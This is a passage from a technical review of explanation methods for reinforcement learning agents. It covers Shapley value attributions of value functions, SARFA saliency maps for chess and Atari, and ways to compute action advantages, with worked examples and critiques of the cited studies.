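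Those zeros also depend on the choice of replacement data. All boards from the agent's own games lead to draws. A board on which the opponent has two open threats is already lost, but an optimal agent never reaches it, so the average never includes it.

Beechey and colleagues chose these examples because they are simple, and acknowledge that a constant policy or a constant value function is uncommon. They found that value attributions also differed from attributions of actual performance in a randomly built grid of 80 states.

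### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

Attributing performance requires letting the agent act without the hidden features. The 2025 framework from Beechey and colleagues does this, and it separates three targets by what v(S) measures when only the features in S are known:

- For behaviour, v(S) is the average probability of an action over the states that match S.
- For outcomes, v(S) is the return the agent would actually collect from s if it had to act on S alone whenever it was in s, and could see everything elsewhere.
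- For predictions, v(S) is the average of the critic's estimates over the states that match S.

Their road-sign example shows how these can differ. The car from earlier reaches a junction where the sign points right and says 10 miles, and it turns right if it can read either the direction or the distance. Either turn leads to the destination, and the routes are equally long. At the next junction the sign points left and says 2 miles, and a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the returns are 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. Direction and distance get equal scores, so each number below applies to both.

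| Target | First junction | Second junction |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (return collected) | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction (return expected by an observer) | −0.25 | +0.25 |

At the first junction, the sign determines which way the car turns but adds nothing to its return, because the other turn would have been just as good. At the second junction, a car that couldn't read the sign would turn at random and collect (9 − 1)/2 = 4 on average. Reading the sign adds 5, and this gain is split between direction and distance.

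Now suppose the car reads only the direction. The distance then has no effect on its turns or its return, but an observer could still use the distance to predict that return. Conditional replacement would give distance a behaviour score of 0.25, because on this route the direction can be inferred from the distance. Testing whether the policy uses the distance would require changing the distance while keeping the direction fixed.

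Outcome and prediction scores can even have opposite signs. In another of their grids, the right move is east in state 1 and north in every other state the agent visits. Moving north from state 1 gives a reward of -1 and leaves the agent where it was. The next table shows what happens in state 1 as the agent, or an observer, learns the state's coordinates. The outcome column comes from Beechey and colleagues, and the prediction column comes from applying their formula to the same grid.

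| Known coordinates | Return collected | Return predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.7 |
| x | 6 | 6 |
| y | 4 | 6.7 |
| x and y | 6 | 6 |

When the agent knows neither coordinate, it moves north six times out of seven, because north is the right move that often in the states it visits. It wastes six moves on average before it goes east, which reduces its return from 6 to 0. Knowing the coordinates helps the agent, so the outcome scores are positive, at +4 for x and +2 for y. The prediction scores are negative, at about −1.2 for x and −0.5 for y, because state 1 is the farthest from the goal of all the states the agent visits, and learning that the agent is there lowers the forecast.

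Something similar happens in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. After the agent's first guess, a clue shows that one letter is in the right place, which leaves two possible codes. The clue gets positive scores for behaviour and outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. Its prediction score is strongly negative because a different clue would have left only one possible code. A reader who saw only the value map could easily conclude that the agent would be better off without the clue.

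Outcome scores need careful interpretation too. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues plausibly explained why a simulated taxi's x-coordinate contributed less to its performance than its y-coordinate. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two. The explanation had sounded convincing because it covered only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over. They advise treating such explanations as hypotheses and testing them, and warn that the scores don't reveal causal mechanisms.

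### When the prediction is the right thing to explain

Attributing V makes sense when the question is about the forecast. Suppose a warehouse robot alerts an operator whenever V falls below a threshold. The operator wants to know what lowered the forecast, whether or not the policy uses the same feature. Developers also have reason to inspect the critic during training, because its errors affect the actor's updates. A value map can reveal errors such as the false coin in CoinRun. It can also suggest that a critic has memorised its training levels. When Hilton and colleagues trained an agent on only 100 levels, its value features focused on irrelevant background objects.

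Prediction scores sometimes match the agent's behaviour closely. In a dice game from Beechey and colleagues, the agent can re-roll one, both or neither of two dice. After each action the game ends with probability one half, and the agent wins if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. When the dice show 3 and 6, their prediction scores are −0.22 and +0.23 respectively. In every state, a die has a negative score exactly when the best policy re-rolls it.

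Prediction scores might one day help guide behaviour, but how well the two match depends on the game. In a game with two dice, each die affects the forecast separately, and the agent can change one without changing the other. A positive score for a feature is not a reason to preserve it. In Gridworld-A, the y-coordinate has a score of +0.5 in the top row, yet the best action is still to move north and leave that row.

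Beechey and colleagues prove that with conditional replacement, each feature's signed prediction score averages to zero over the states the agent visits, so the average can't show which features matter most to the critic. In Gridworld-A, for example, the scores of −0.5 in the bottom row cancel the scores of +0.5 in the top row. Averaging the absolute scores avoids the cancellation but hides whether a feature raises or lowers the forecast.

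### Approximating the scores with FastSVERL

Exact scores are practical only in small problems, so FastSVERL, the approximation method from Beechey and Şimşek, trains one network to estimate v(S) and another to turn those estimates into Shapley values.

The averaging network receives a state in which an out-of-range value replaces every hidden feature, and it learns to predict the critic's estimate for the complete state. It can't always match this estimate, because many states look identical once some features are hidden. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the critic's estimates over those states, which is v(S).

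The scoring network receives the complete state and outputs a score for each feature. During training, the program picks random sets of features and adjusts the network so that the scores in each set add up as closely as possible to v(S) − v(∅). It picks the sets with probabilities that make the Shapley values the best overall fit. A final correction adds the same amount to every score so that they sum to v(N) − v(∅), where N is the set of all features.

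Outcome scores take an extra step because they need the return of an agent that acts with some features hidden. FastSVERL trains an additional value function for this, using either new or previously recorded experience. Prediction scores are much easier to produce because they need only a set of visited states and the critic's estimates for them. This may be partly why people attribute V even when they want to explain performance.

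Beechey and Şimşek tested the method on a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, for which they could calculate exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for outcome scores and the two steps leading up to them, though errors in the averaging step carried over into the scores. In larger versions, with up to 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, the number of training updates stayed about the same. No exact answers exist for comparison at that size, so a low training error shows only that the scoring network agrees with the averaging network, which could itself be wrong. The larger tests also covered only explanations of behaviour, not of value estimates.

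In a test more relevant to value estimates, the researchers trained the explanation networks alongside a DQN agent that was still learning the small version of Mastermind. The critic's estimates change as the policy improves, so old explanations go out of date. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error spiked when the agent improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. Anyone who uses this method to monitor a critic during training should therefore check that the explanations match its current estimates.

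They also tried removing the averaging network and replacing each average with a single randomly chosen matching state. In a test on behaviour scores, this halved the total training time and gave more accurate results. Continuous states remain difficult because recorded experience covers them too thinly to determine which states match a given set of features.

### Using value attributions to train the actor

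The RSA2C algorithm in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calculates Shapley values for the critic's V during training and uses them to determine which features the actor should weight most heavily.

The actor keeps a collection of example states, each with its own learned coefficients. In a new state s, its average action is a weighted sum of these coefficients, and examples similar to s get more weight. The similarity between s and an example z is

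k(s, z) = exp(−½ Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ − zᵢ)²),

where wᵢ is the importance of feature i to the value critic, with a small positive minimum. If wᵢ is large, states that differ in feature i count as dissimilar, so the actor can easily learn different actions for them. If wᵢ is tiny, the actor treats them as nearly the same. The value critic doesn't use these weights itself, because errors in its attributions could then feed back into its value estimates.

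Li and colleagues tested RSA2C on three simulated control tasks, which were swinging up a pendulum (3 input features), walking on two legs (24) and walking on four (105). The table shows average returns over 10 random seeds, where higher is better.

| Method | Pendulum | BipedalWalker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA2C, ignoring correlations between features | −140 | 279 | 962 |
| RSA2C, modelling those correlations | −142 | 276 | 971 |
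| RSA2C with equal weights | −693 | 265 | 957 |
| RSA2C without Shapley weights | −719 | 264 | 954 |
| Earlier kernel actor-critic | −900 | 225 | 965 |
| SAC | −161 | 314 | 3,764 |
| PPO | −205 | 202 | 677 |

The Shapley weights make a huge difference on Pendulum, a small one on BipedalWalker and almost none on Ant. On Ant, the earlier kernel method, which lacks these weights, does about as well as RSA2C, and SAC does far better than both. Li and colleagues attribute this to their kernel method's limited capacity when there are many features. RSA2C coped well with noisy observations. At the highest noise level in the main BipedalWalker test, its average return was still about 270, while SAC's had fallen from 314 to 252.

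The Pendulum result is evidence that value attributions can help an actor learn, but much weaker evidence that the highlighted features matter to the choice of action. RSA2C builds the weights into the actor's formula, so a feature that is important to V gets more influence over the actor. A policy trained without the weights might not rely on the same features. The size of the weights also controls how similar states have to be before the actor treats them alike, which could account for some of the gain. Shuffling the learned weights among the features would test this, because it would keep their sizes but break the link to the critic's attributions. The reported comparisons don't include that control.

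The two versions of RSA2C also differ in which features they treat as important. Early in Pendulum training, the version that ignores correlations ranks the cosine of the pendulum's angle first and the sine last, while the version that models correlations emphasises the sine. Li and colleagues offer a physical explanation for each ranking. The two versions end up with almost the same return, so good performance doesn't show that either ranking is the correct one.

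By the end of training, the version that ignores correlations ranks angular velocity last. This makes sense for V, since a balanced pendulum's velocity is usually close to zero and explains little of the difference in value between states. But a controller still needs the velocity to tell whether the pendulum is falling or returning to upright, and two states with the same angle can require opposite pushes.

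## Methods that explain one chosen action in game-playing agents

Because value maps can't explain a choice between actions, researchers have built saliency methods for game-playing agents around the chosen action. Many of these methods perturb the input, for example by blurring a patch of the screen or removing a piece from the board, and differ mainly in which output they compare before and after the change. The main example is SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which was developed in response to shortcomings in two earlier scores.

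### Two earlier scores

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied A3C agents. Their program blurs a small round area of the current frame, so that a ball there becomes a smudge and the agent is less certain where it is. With s as the original state and s′ as the blurred one, the program calculates two scores:

S_V = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

S_π = ½ ‖ℓ(s) − ℓ(s′)‖²

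Here ℓ is the list of the policy's logits, one per action, and the second formula adds up their squared changes. The program repeats this at every fifth pixel in each direction, then draws the policy scores in blue and the value scores in red.

The policy and value maps often highlighted different parts of the screen. In Space Invaders, the policy map highlighted an alien when the agent began to aim at it, while the value map still highlighted the alien it had just shot. The value map highlighted the new target only when the agent was about to hit it.

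Greydanus and colleagues first thought that their Pong agent set up a winning shot by luring its opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise sequence of moves that works against this predictable opponent. The maps suggest this explanation but don't confirm it, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) proposes testing such inferences by intervention.

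Neither score is specific to the action the agent took. S_π adds up changes over all actions, so a feature can score highly because it affects the choice between two moves the agent would never make. S_π is also computed from logits, so if blurring a patch lowers every logit by the same amount, S_π is positive even though the action probabilities stay the same. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because logits gave sharper maps than probabilities did.

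Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects for one action. Their program finds the objects on an Atari screen, paints over one of them with the background colour and calculates

w = Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a),

where a is the action the agent chose in the original state. They call an object with a positive score "good", because its presence raises the return expected after a, and one with a negative score "bad". Sundar (2018), in *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, uses the same approach but subtracts in the opposite order, so there a negative score supports the action. Anyone comparing these maps should check the sign first.

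The score w is an ordinary perturbation attribution of the Q-value, so it reflects rewards that the agent would collect anyway, as the Q-value map for the swerving car does.

Iyer and colleagues also tested whether their maps help people predict an agent's next move. Forty participants watched clips of Ms. Pac-Man, after which half saw object saliency maps and half saw ordinary screenshots. The map group predicted 58.0% of moves correctly and the screenshot group 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. Results varied a lot between scenes. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would keep going down towards some pellets.

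### The white queen and the c6 pawn

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduces SARFA with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6 (Bb6), trapping Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop, so a useful saliency map should highlight that knight.

The white queen on d1 plays no part in this tactic, but both earlier methods highlight it. Removing the queen makes White's position much worse, which lowers V(s) and the Q-value of Bb6. It also lowers the Q-values of White's other moves by roughly the same amount, so the queen is not a reason to prefer Bb6 to any of them.

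Removing Black's pawn on c6 raises the Q-value of another move, Bb4, but doesn't change the Q-value of Bb6. The policy changes, so S_π is positive and the map marks the pawn, even though Puri and colleagues consider it irrelevant to Bb6.

These cases motivate two requirements. Specificity means a feature should score highly if removing it makes the chosen action worse relative to the others, which rules out the queen. Relevance means a feature should score low if removing it changes the expected rewards of other actions, which is meant to rule out the pawn.

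### How SARFA calculates a score

Let â be the action to explain, s the current state and s′ the state after removing feature f. SARFA considers only actions that are legal in both states.

1. A softmax turns the Q-values into positive shares that add up to 1. The chosen action's share is P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a). Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the shares unchanged.
2. The drop in this share is Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â). It measures specificity.
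3. A second softmax leaves out â and gives each remaining action its share among the rest, P_rem(s,a). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much these shares change: D = Σ P_rem(s′,a) log [P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)], summed over all actions except â. It is zero if the shares stay the same.
4. The relevance term is K = 1/(1 + D), which falls from 1 towards 0 as D grows.
5. The score is the harmonic mean of the two terms, S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

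A harmonic mean is low whenever either of its terms is low. Removing the white queen barely changes the shares, so Δp and S are close to zero. When Δp is much smaller than K, the score S is close to 2Δp whatever the exact value of K, so the relevance term mostly affects the scores of features with a large Δp.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong when reimplementing the method. The appendix of *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) prints K as the divergence itself, which would give higher scores to the changes that SARFA is meant to penalise.

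### A car that can also brake

The car from earlier can show how the formula works. Suppose it now has a third option, braking, and a third feature, z, which is another car close behind that makes braking dangerous. This time a car that brakes still collects the whole bonus. The Q-values are

Q(straight) = 2 + 6x − 4y

Q(swerve) = 1 + 6x

Q(brake) = 6x − 3z.

With the bonus, the obstacle and the car behind all present (x = y = z = 1), the Q-values are 4, 7 and 3, so the car swerves. Swerving's share of the summed exponentials is e⁷ / (e⁴ + e⁷ + e³) = 1,096.6 / 1,171.3 = 0.936. The table shows the effect of setting each feature to zero.

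| | All present | No bonus | No obstacle | No car behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(straight) | 4 | −2 | 8 | 4 |
| Q(swerve) | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Q(brake) | 3 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| Share of swerving | 0.936 | 0.936 | 0.268 | 0.705 |
| Δp | | 0 | 0.669 | 0.231 |
| Remaining shares, straight and brake | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.993, 0.007 | 0.119, 0.881 |
| D | | 0 | 0.280 | 0.829 |
| K | | 1 | 0.781 | 0.547 |
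| SARFA score | | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

For the obstacle, D = 0.993 × log(0.993/0.731) + 0.007 × log(0.007/0.269) = 0.280, using natural logarithms and unrounded probabilities. This gives K = 1/1.280 = 0.781 and S = 2 × 0.781 × 0.669 / (0.781 + 0.669) = 0.72.

The bonus raises all three Q-values equally, so it gets a score of zero. The obstacle gets the highest score because the car would drive straight without it. The score w from Iyer and colleagues would be 6 for the bonus and 0 for the other two features, although only the bonus has no bearing on the choice.

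### Evidence from chess players

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000, roughly strong club level. They gave the players 15 puzzles, each with either no map or a map from one of the three methods.

| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus and colleagues | Iyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
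| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points over no map, while the other maps lowered it. But the paper's text doesn't match its table. The text describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than no map, but in the table they are by far the worst. According to the introduction, SARFA is nearly 25% more accurate and takes 31% less time than existing approaches. In the table, its success rate is 32 points higher than one earlier method's and 48 points higher than the other's, and its average time is 6% and 34% shorter, respectively. The comparison with no map is therefore more reliable than the comparison between methods, though the paper reports no margins of error for either.

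Even a reliable result would show only that the maps are good hints. A chess teacher who knew nothing about how Stockfish chose its move would also help players solve the puzzles by circling the important pieces.

The second test compared the maps with expert judgement. Three players rated above 2200 marked the important pieces in each of 100 puzzles with a single correct move, and a majority vote determined the final labels. SARFA matched these labels better than the two earlier methods, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.92. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen important piece gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unimportant one, so random scores would give 0.5. The AUC was still 0.92 after the researchers removed from each position either a random piece that the experts considered unimportant or a piece with a low SARFA score.

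Puri and colleagues also tried Δp alone, K alone, and the average, geometric mean and minimum of the two. The harmonic mean agreed best with the experts. This supports the formula for tactical puzzles, where a move usually works because of the few pieces involved. It is weaker evidence for positions where a move is best because the alternatives are bad.

In individual examples, SARFA's maps depend on the action. In one position, the map for the queen move Qd4 highlights a pawn on g7 that the queen would protect, while the maps for two other good moves don't highlight it. In another, Stockfish sacrifices its queen on h7. The map highlights the bishop that guards the opposing king's escape square and the rook that gives checkmate after the king captures the queen.

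SARFA also did well on the chosen action's advantage in the Atari benchmark by Huber and colleagues, provided the test perturbed the screen the same way SARFA did to make its map.

### Problems with the formula

Specificity and relevance conflict for the obstacle. Removing it leaves Q(swerve) at 7 and raises Q(straight) from 4 to 8. The obstacle should score high on specificity because swerving no longer has the highest Q-value without it, but low on relevance because the Q-value that changed belongs to another action. With K fixed at 1, the obstacle would score 0.80, but the relevance term reduces this to 0.72.

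A feature that raised Q(swerve) by about 3.7 would produce the same Δp without changing the remaining shares, so it would score the full 0.80. The obstacle scores lower, yet it adds more to swerving's lead over driving straight (4 units). SARFA therefore gives higher scores to features that make the chosen action better than to features that make an alternative worse, even though both can be good reasons for the choice.

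The c6 pawn is therefore also a less clear-cut case than Puri and colleagues suggest. The pawn lowers the Q-value of Bb4 much as the obstacle lowers the Q-value of driving straight. Leaving the pawn out of the explanation is reasonable if Bb4 would still be far worse than Bb6 without it, but if Bb4 would become the better move, the pawn is an important part of the reason for playing Bb6.

The relevance term can also penalise a feature for reordering actions that the agent rejects. Removing the car behind ranks braking above driving straight, but swerving remains the best choice. This reordering gives the car behind a divergence of 0.829, about three times that of the obstacle, although removing the obstacle changes a Q-value by more.

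With only two actions, the relevance term has no effect, because the single remaining action always has a share of 1, which makes D 0 and K 1. With the car's original two actions, the obstacle scores 0.81. Adding the option to brake lowers this to 0.72, even though the car doesn't brake and the obstacle doesn't affect braking.

Another problem is the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies all Q-values by that number and leaves the best policy unchanged. But the softmax responds to the absolute size of the differences, so the SARFA scores change:

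| Rewards multiplied by | Bonus | Obstacle | Car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At the largest scale, swerving keeps nearly all of the softmax share unless another action has a higher Q-value, so the car behind disappears from the map. In chess, the choice between pawns and centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) has the same effect. If one move is 0.05 pawns better than another, its share is 1.05 times as large when the unit is a pawn and 148 times as large when the unit is a centipawn. Dividing the Q-values by a stated constant before the softmax would at least make the scale explicit, but someone still has to choose the constant.

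The problem is smaller when the agent has its own softmax policy. The Atari agents that Puri and colleagues explain were trained with A3C, which has no Q-value output, so the formula presumably used the policy's logits. If so, P(s,â) is the policy's actual probability of the action, and the map explains the agent's behaviour instead of its expected reward. The scale of the logits already determines how the agent acts, so no one has to choose it.

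Negative values of Δp, which occur when removing a feature makes the chosen action look better, are harder to interpret. Suppose the car's Q-value of 7 for swerving already includes a loss of 1 because the road is wet. On a dry road, the share of swerving would rise from 0.936 to 0.976, which gives Δp = −0.039 and a score of −0.08. Puri and colleagues define scores as lying between 0 and 1 and give no rule for this case.

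Larger negative values of Δp make the harmonic mean meaningless. With K = 0.4, a Δp of −0.3 gives a score of −2.4, a Δp of −0.5 gives +4, and a Δp of −0.4 makes the denominator zero. Δp can take such values when an agent has many nearly tied actions. Setting all negative scores to zero avoids the arithmetic problem but hides the features that count against the action.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. SARFA removes pieces but never adds any, so it can't show that an empty square or an open file matters. Removing a piece can also create an impossible position. The method perturbs one feature at a time, so if the car at the junction can use either of two items on the road sign, both would score zero. The formula is also undefined for the piece that moves, because removing that piece makes the move illegal.

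### Attributing the advantage or the action gap instead

The Q-values that SARFA uses are also enough to calculate the action gaps, so a direct attribution requires no further runs of the agent. The next table compares the scores for removing each feature of the three-action car. The row for V assumes a greedy policy, the row for S_π assumes logits equal to the Q-values, and the row for the advantage assumes a policy that picks each action a third of the time.

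| Score | Bonus | Obstacle | Car behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greydanus and colleagues, S_V | 18 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Greydanus and colleagues, S_π | 54 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Iyer and colleagues, w | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| SARFA | 0 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Advantage of swerving | 0 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Gap between swerving and driving straight | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Gap between swerving and braking | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The last four rows all remove the bonus, so removing it doesn't require SARFA's softmax. The gaps also show which alternative each feature rules out. The obstacle is a reason not to drive straight, and the car behind is a reason not to brake. SARFA combines these reasons into one map, and its scores are not amounts of reward.

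The gaps keep their sign, so a feature that counts against swerving gets a negative score. Multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the scores by ten and leaves the relative brightness of the map unchanged. SARFA's scores also have no meaningful total, unlike Shapley values of a gap.

SARFA distinguishes the obstacle from the car behind more clearly than the gap attributions do. It scores the obstacle more than twice as high, because only removing the obstacle changes the car's decision. The gap attributions are similar, at 4 for the obstacle and 3 for the car behind, so a reader also needs the gaps themselves to see the difference. Swerving leads driving straight by 3, so removing the obstacle reverses the order. Swerving leads braking by 4, so removing the car behind leaves swerving ahead by 1. Reporting each gap next to its attribution shows this difference.

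In a game with dozens of legal moves, showing a separate map for every alternative is impractical. SARFA can quickly find candidate features, which one can then examine by attributing the gap between the chosen action and the runner-up. But comparing with the runner-up alone can miss relevant features. In the driving example, the runner-up is driving straight, so its map leaves out the car behind. The advantage includes both alternatives, but it depends on the policy. For a greedy car, the scores would be 1 for the obstacle and 0 for the car behind.

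### What later methods use

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024. It lists 32 works on saliency maps, of which 15 use attention, 10 use perturbation and 7 use gradients. The perturbation methods measure changes in different outputs. Some compare the policy and V before and after the perturbation, as Greydanus and colleagues do, while others compare Q-values, as SARFA does. A method published by Yan in 2023 blurs the screen and measures the change in the advantage, which is close to the direct attribution described above.

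Saulières also describes a user study that compared object saliency maps with reward decomposition, which splits an action's Q-value into types of reward, such as points gained and damage avoided. Participants understood the agent better when the explanation included reward decomposition, though it may have overloaded some of them. A saliency map shows which object matters, but not what the agent could gain or lose from it.

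More recent methods also differ in which output they attribute. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mainly uses layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output's score backwards through the network, and repeats its key results with gradients and perturbation. Qian and colleagues' Atari method attributes the policy's decision.

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, calculates a Shapley value for every chess piece except the kings. The method first converts Stockfish's evaluation of s centipawns into White's winning probability, 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368 s)), so a one-pawn advantage for White always corresponds to about 59%. The Shapley values add up to the position's winning probability minus the 50% assigned to a board with only the two kings.

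In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 gets a score that favours Black, because without it White could give checkmate in several of the altered positions. In another, a rook blocked in by pawns contributes 0.32 to its side, while the opponent's more mobile rook contributes 0.56.

Spinnato points out that these scores show how each piece affects the position's value, while SARFA explains why the engine chose a move. As value attributions, they would credit the white queen in the Bb6 position. Attributing the evaluations after two different moves and subtracting the scores would show how much each piece contributes to the action gap, as long as both moves remain possible when pieces are removed.

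*Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) extends the idea of discarding whatever the actions have in common beyond saliency maps, to models that predict the future. If two models differ by the same amount for every action, the method treats them as equivalent, because the difference can't change which action ranks highest. It keeps only the contrasts between pairs of actions. In the car example, such a model could ignore the bonus.

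Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, contrast two moves without scoring the pieces on the current board. They argue that the quality of a move depends on what it makes possible later, which may not be visible yet. Their method, BinProp, works in two stages:

- A language model proposes chess motifs in the form of short programs that return true or false for a position, such as whether the player to move is ahead in material. BinProp keeps motifs that are true more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, and rejects most motifs that largely overlap with one it already has.
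- To explain a move, Stockfish plays out several continuations after that move and after a weaker alternative. BinProp selects the motifs that best separate the two groups of positions and that also distinguish winning from losing positions in general. A language model then puts them into words.

Press and Golubev tested the motifs on new positions, including some that begin with the better move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. These help reveal motifs that distinguish the two groups only by accident. In one case, a black pawn on d6 separated the groups, but the pawn was still there after the advantage had gone. They scored each motif by its lowest accuracy on three kinds of position: after the better move, after the weaker one, and after a later mistake. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as the language model, the average score was 3.1% when the model proposed explanations directly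 and 29.6% with BinProp.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval is 48.5% to 70.9%, so the overall preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev state that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. BinProp can help a player learn why one move is better than another, but it can't show which parts of the board the engine's evaluation depends on.

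## Computing an advantage when the agent does not output one

Attributing an advantage or an action gap requires values that many agents don't output. A PPO agent's critic outputs only V(s), and developers sometimes release an agent without its critic, leaving only the policy. The ways to compute them depend on what the agent outputs.

| Available output | Formula for A(s,a) | Extra cost | Main weakness |
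|---|---|---|---|
| Q for every action | Q(s,a) − Σ_b π(b\|s) Q(s,b) | None | Small difference between large numbers |
| Q for an action supplied as input | Q(s,a) − average Q of sampled actions | One run of the critic per sample | Sampling noise |
| V only | r + γV(s′) − V(s) | One simulated step per altered input | Noise, and the need for a new next state |
| V only, plus recorded episodes | Output of a newly trained network | Training | Explains the new network, not the agent's critic |
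| Policy only | α log π(a\|s), minus its average over actions | None | Holds only for certain policies |

### When the critic outputs Q-values

If the critic gives a Q-value for every action, one run supplies everything the formula needs, so the subtraction costs almost nothing.

Removing a feature can change the policy's probabilities as well as the Q-values, and the program can either recompute the probabilities or freeze them at their original values. Recomputing follows the definition of the advantage. Freezing turns the attribution into a weighted average of action-gap attributions with fixed weights, which removes the effect of changes in the policy's confidence. For the car that swerves 90% of the time because of a roadside cone, the cone's score for the advantage of swerving is −1.2 with recomputed probabilities and 0 with frozen ones. But freezing is useless for a greedy policy,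 because all the weight stays on the chosen action, and that action's advantage and every feature's score are then zero for every input.

Subtracting V from Q can also leave mostly error. Wang and colleagues report that after training on the Atari game Seaquest, an agent's average state value was about 15, while the average gap between its best and second-best actions was about 0.04. A 1% error in one action's Q-value would be almost four times that gap. A good reason to compute V from the same network's Q-values is that errors affecting every action equally then cancel, which they wouldn't if V came from a separate value network.

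For continuous actions such as steering angles, the program can't list every action, so it samples n actions uᵢ from the policy and averages their Q-values:

A(s,a) ≈ Q(s,a) − (1/n) Σᵢ Q(s,uᵢ).

*Sample Efficient Actor-Critic with Experience Replay* (2016) builds a similar sampled average into the critic, with n = 5. Five samples can be enough for training because errors average out over many updates, but they don't average out in a single explanation. If the Q-values of the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 2, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.9. Reducing that to 0.09 takes 500 samples.

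Reusing the same random draws before and after removing a feature avoids much of this noise. If the policy is a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and standard deviation σ(s), each sampled action is μ(s) + σ(s)εᵢ, where εᵢ is a standard normal draw. The program can keep every εᵢ fixed while μ and σ change.

### Why a dueling network's streams are not V and A

The streams named V and A in a dueling network do not necessarily output the state value and the advantage. Training compares only their sum, the Q-values, with a target, so it does not determine how Q is split between them. Adding any amount to the V stream and subtracting it from every output of the A stream leaves Q unchanged.

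That amount can depend on the state, so it can change the attribution. In the two-action car example, the value stream could output 0 everywhere while the advantage stream outputs 1 + 6x for swerving and 2 + 6x − 4y for driving straight. The Q-values would be correct, but an attribution map of the advantage stream's output for swerving would give 6 units of credit to the bonus and none to the obstacle.

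Wang and colleagues consider two ways to remove this freedom:

- Subtracting the maximum: Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − max_b A(s,b). The best action's Q-value then equals V(s), so the value stream estimates the value of the greedy policy.
- Subtracting the mean: Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) − (1/k) Σ_b A(s,b), where k is the number of actions. The value stream then equals the plain average of the Q-values.

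Wang and colleagues chose the mean and describe the resulting streams as off-target by a constant. This constant is the same for every action in a state but varies between states. For a greedy car, the value stream is 0.5 too low on an empty road and 1.5 too low when the bonus and the obstacle are present. A map of the value stream therefore gives the obstacle −2, whereas a map of the greedy policy's value would give it −1.

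Tang, Munos and colleagues (2023), in *VA-learning as a more efficient alternative to Q-learning*, explain that such a value stream represents the average return from choosing the first action uniformly at random and following the target policy afterwards. Some Atari agents choose among 18 actions, many of which may do nothing, so this average can be far from the return the agent usually gets. Tang and colleagues propose weighting the average by how often the agent took each action while collecting its training data, which made their agents learn faster on Atari. But those frequencies cover the whole training history, so the value stream still doesn't give the value of the final policy.

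A dueling network outputs Q-values, so the formula for ordinary Q-values applies, with the current policy's action probabilities as weights. Attributions of the advantage stream itself should use its values after the subtraction, because the raw outputs can still contain an arbitrary term that depends only on the state.

This affects how to read the Enduro maps. Wang and colleagues computed the absolute gradient of each stream with respect to the input frames, using the action with the highest advantage for the advantage stream. In the maps, the value stream responds to the road and horizon, and the advantage stream responds mainly to a car close ahead. That contrast makes sense because distant cars affect future reward whichever way the agent steers now, while a nearby car makes the choice of steering matter.

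The formula for the maps doesn't specify whether the mean was subtracted before taking the gradient. If it wasn't, the advantage map could include features that affect every action equally. But the advantage map is almost blank on the open road, where a large shared term would probably have shown up too, so the contrast between the maps is still reasonable evidence. Because the maps use absolute gradients, they can't show whether a car raised or lowered either output.

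### When the critic outputs only V

PPO and A3C agents have no Q-values, but their training already estimates the advantage of each action taken. The simplest such estimate is the one-step error, where s′ is now the next state:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

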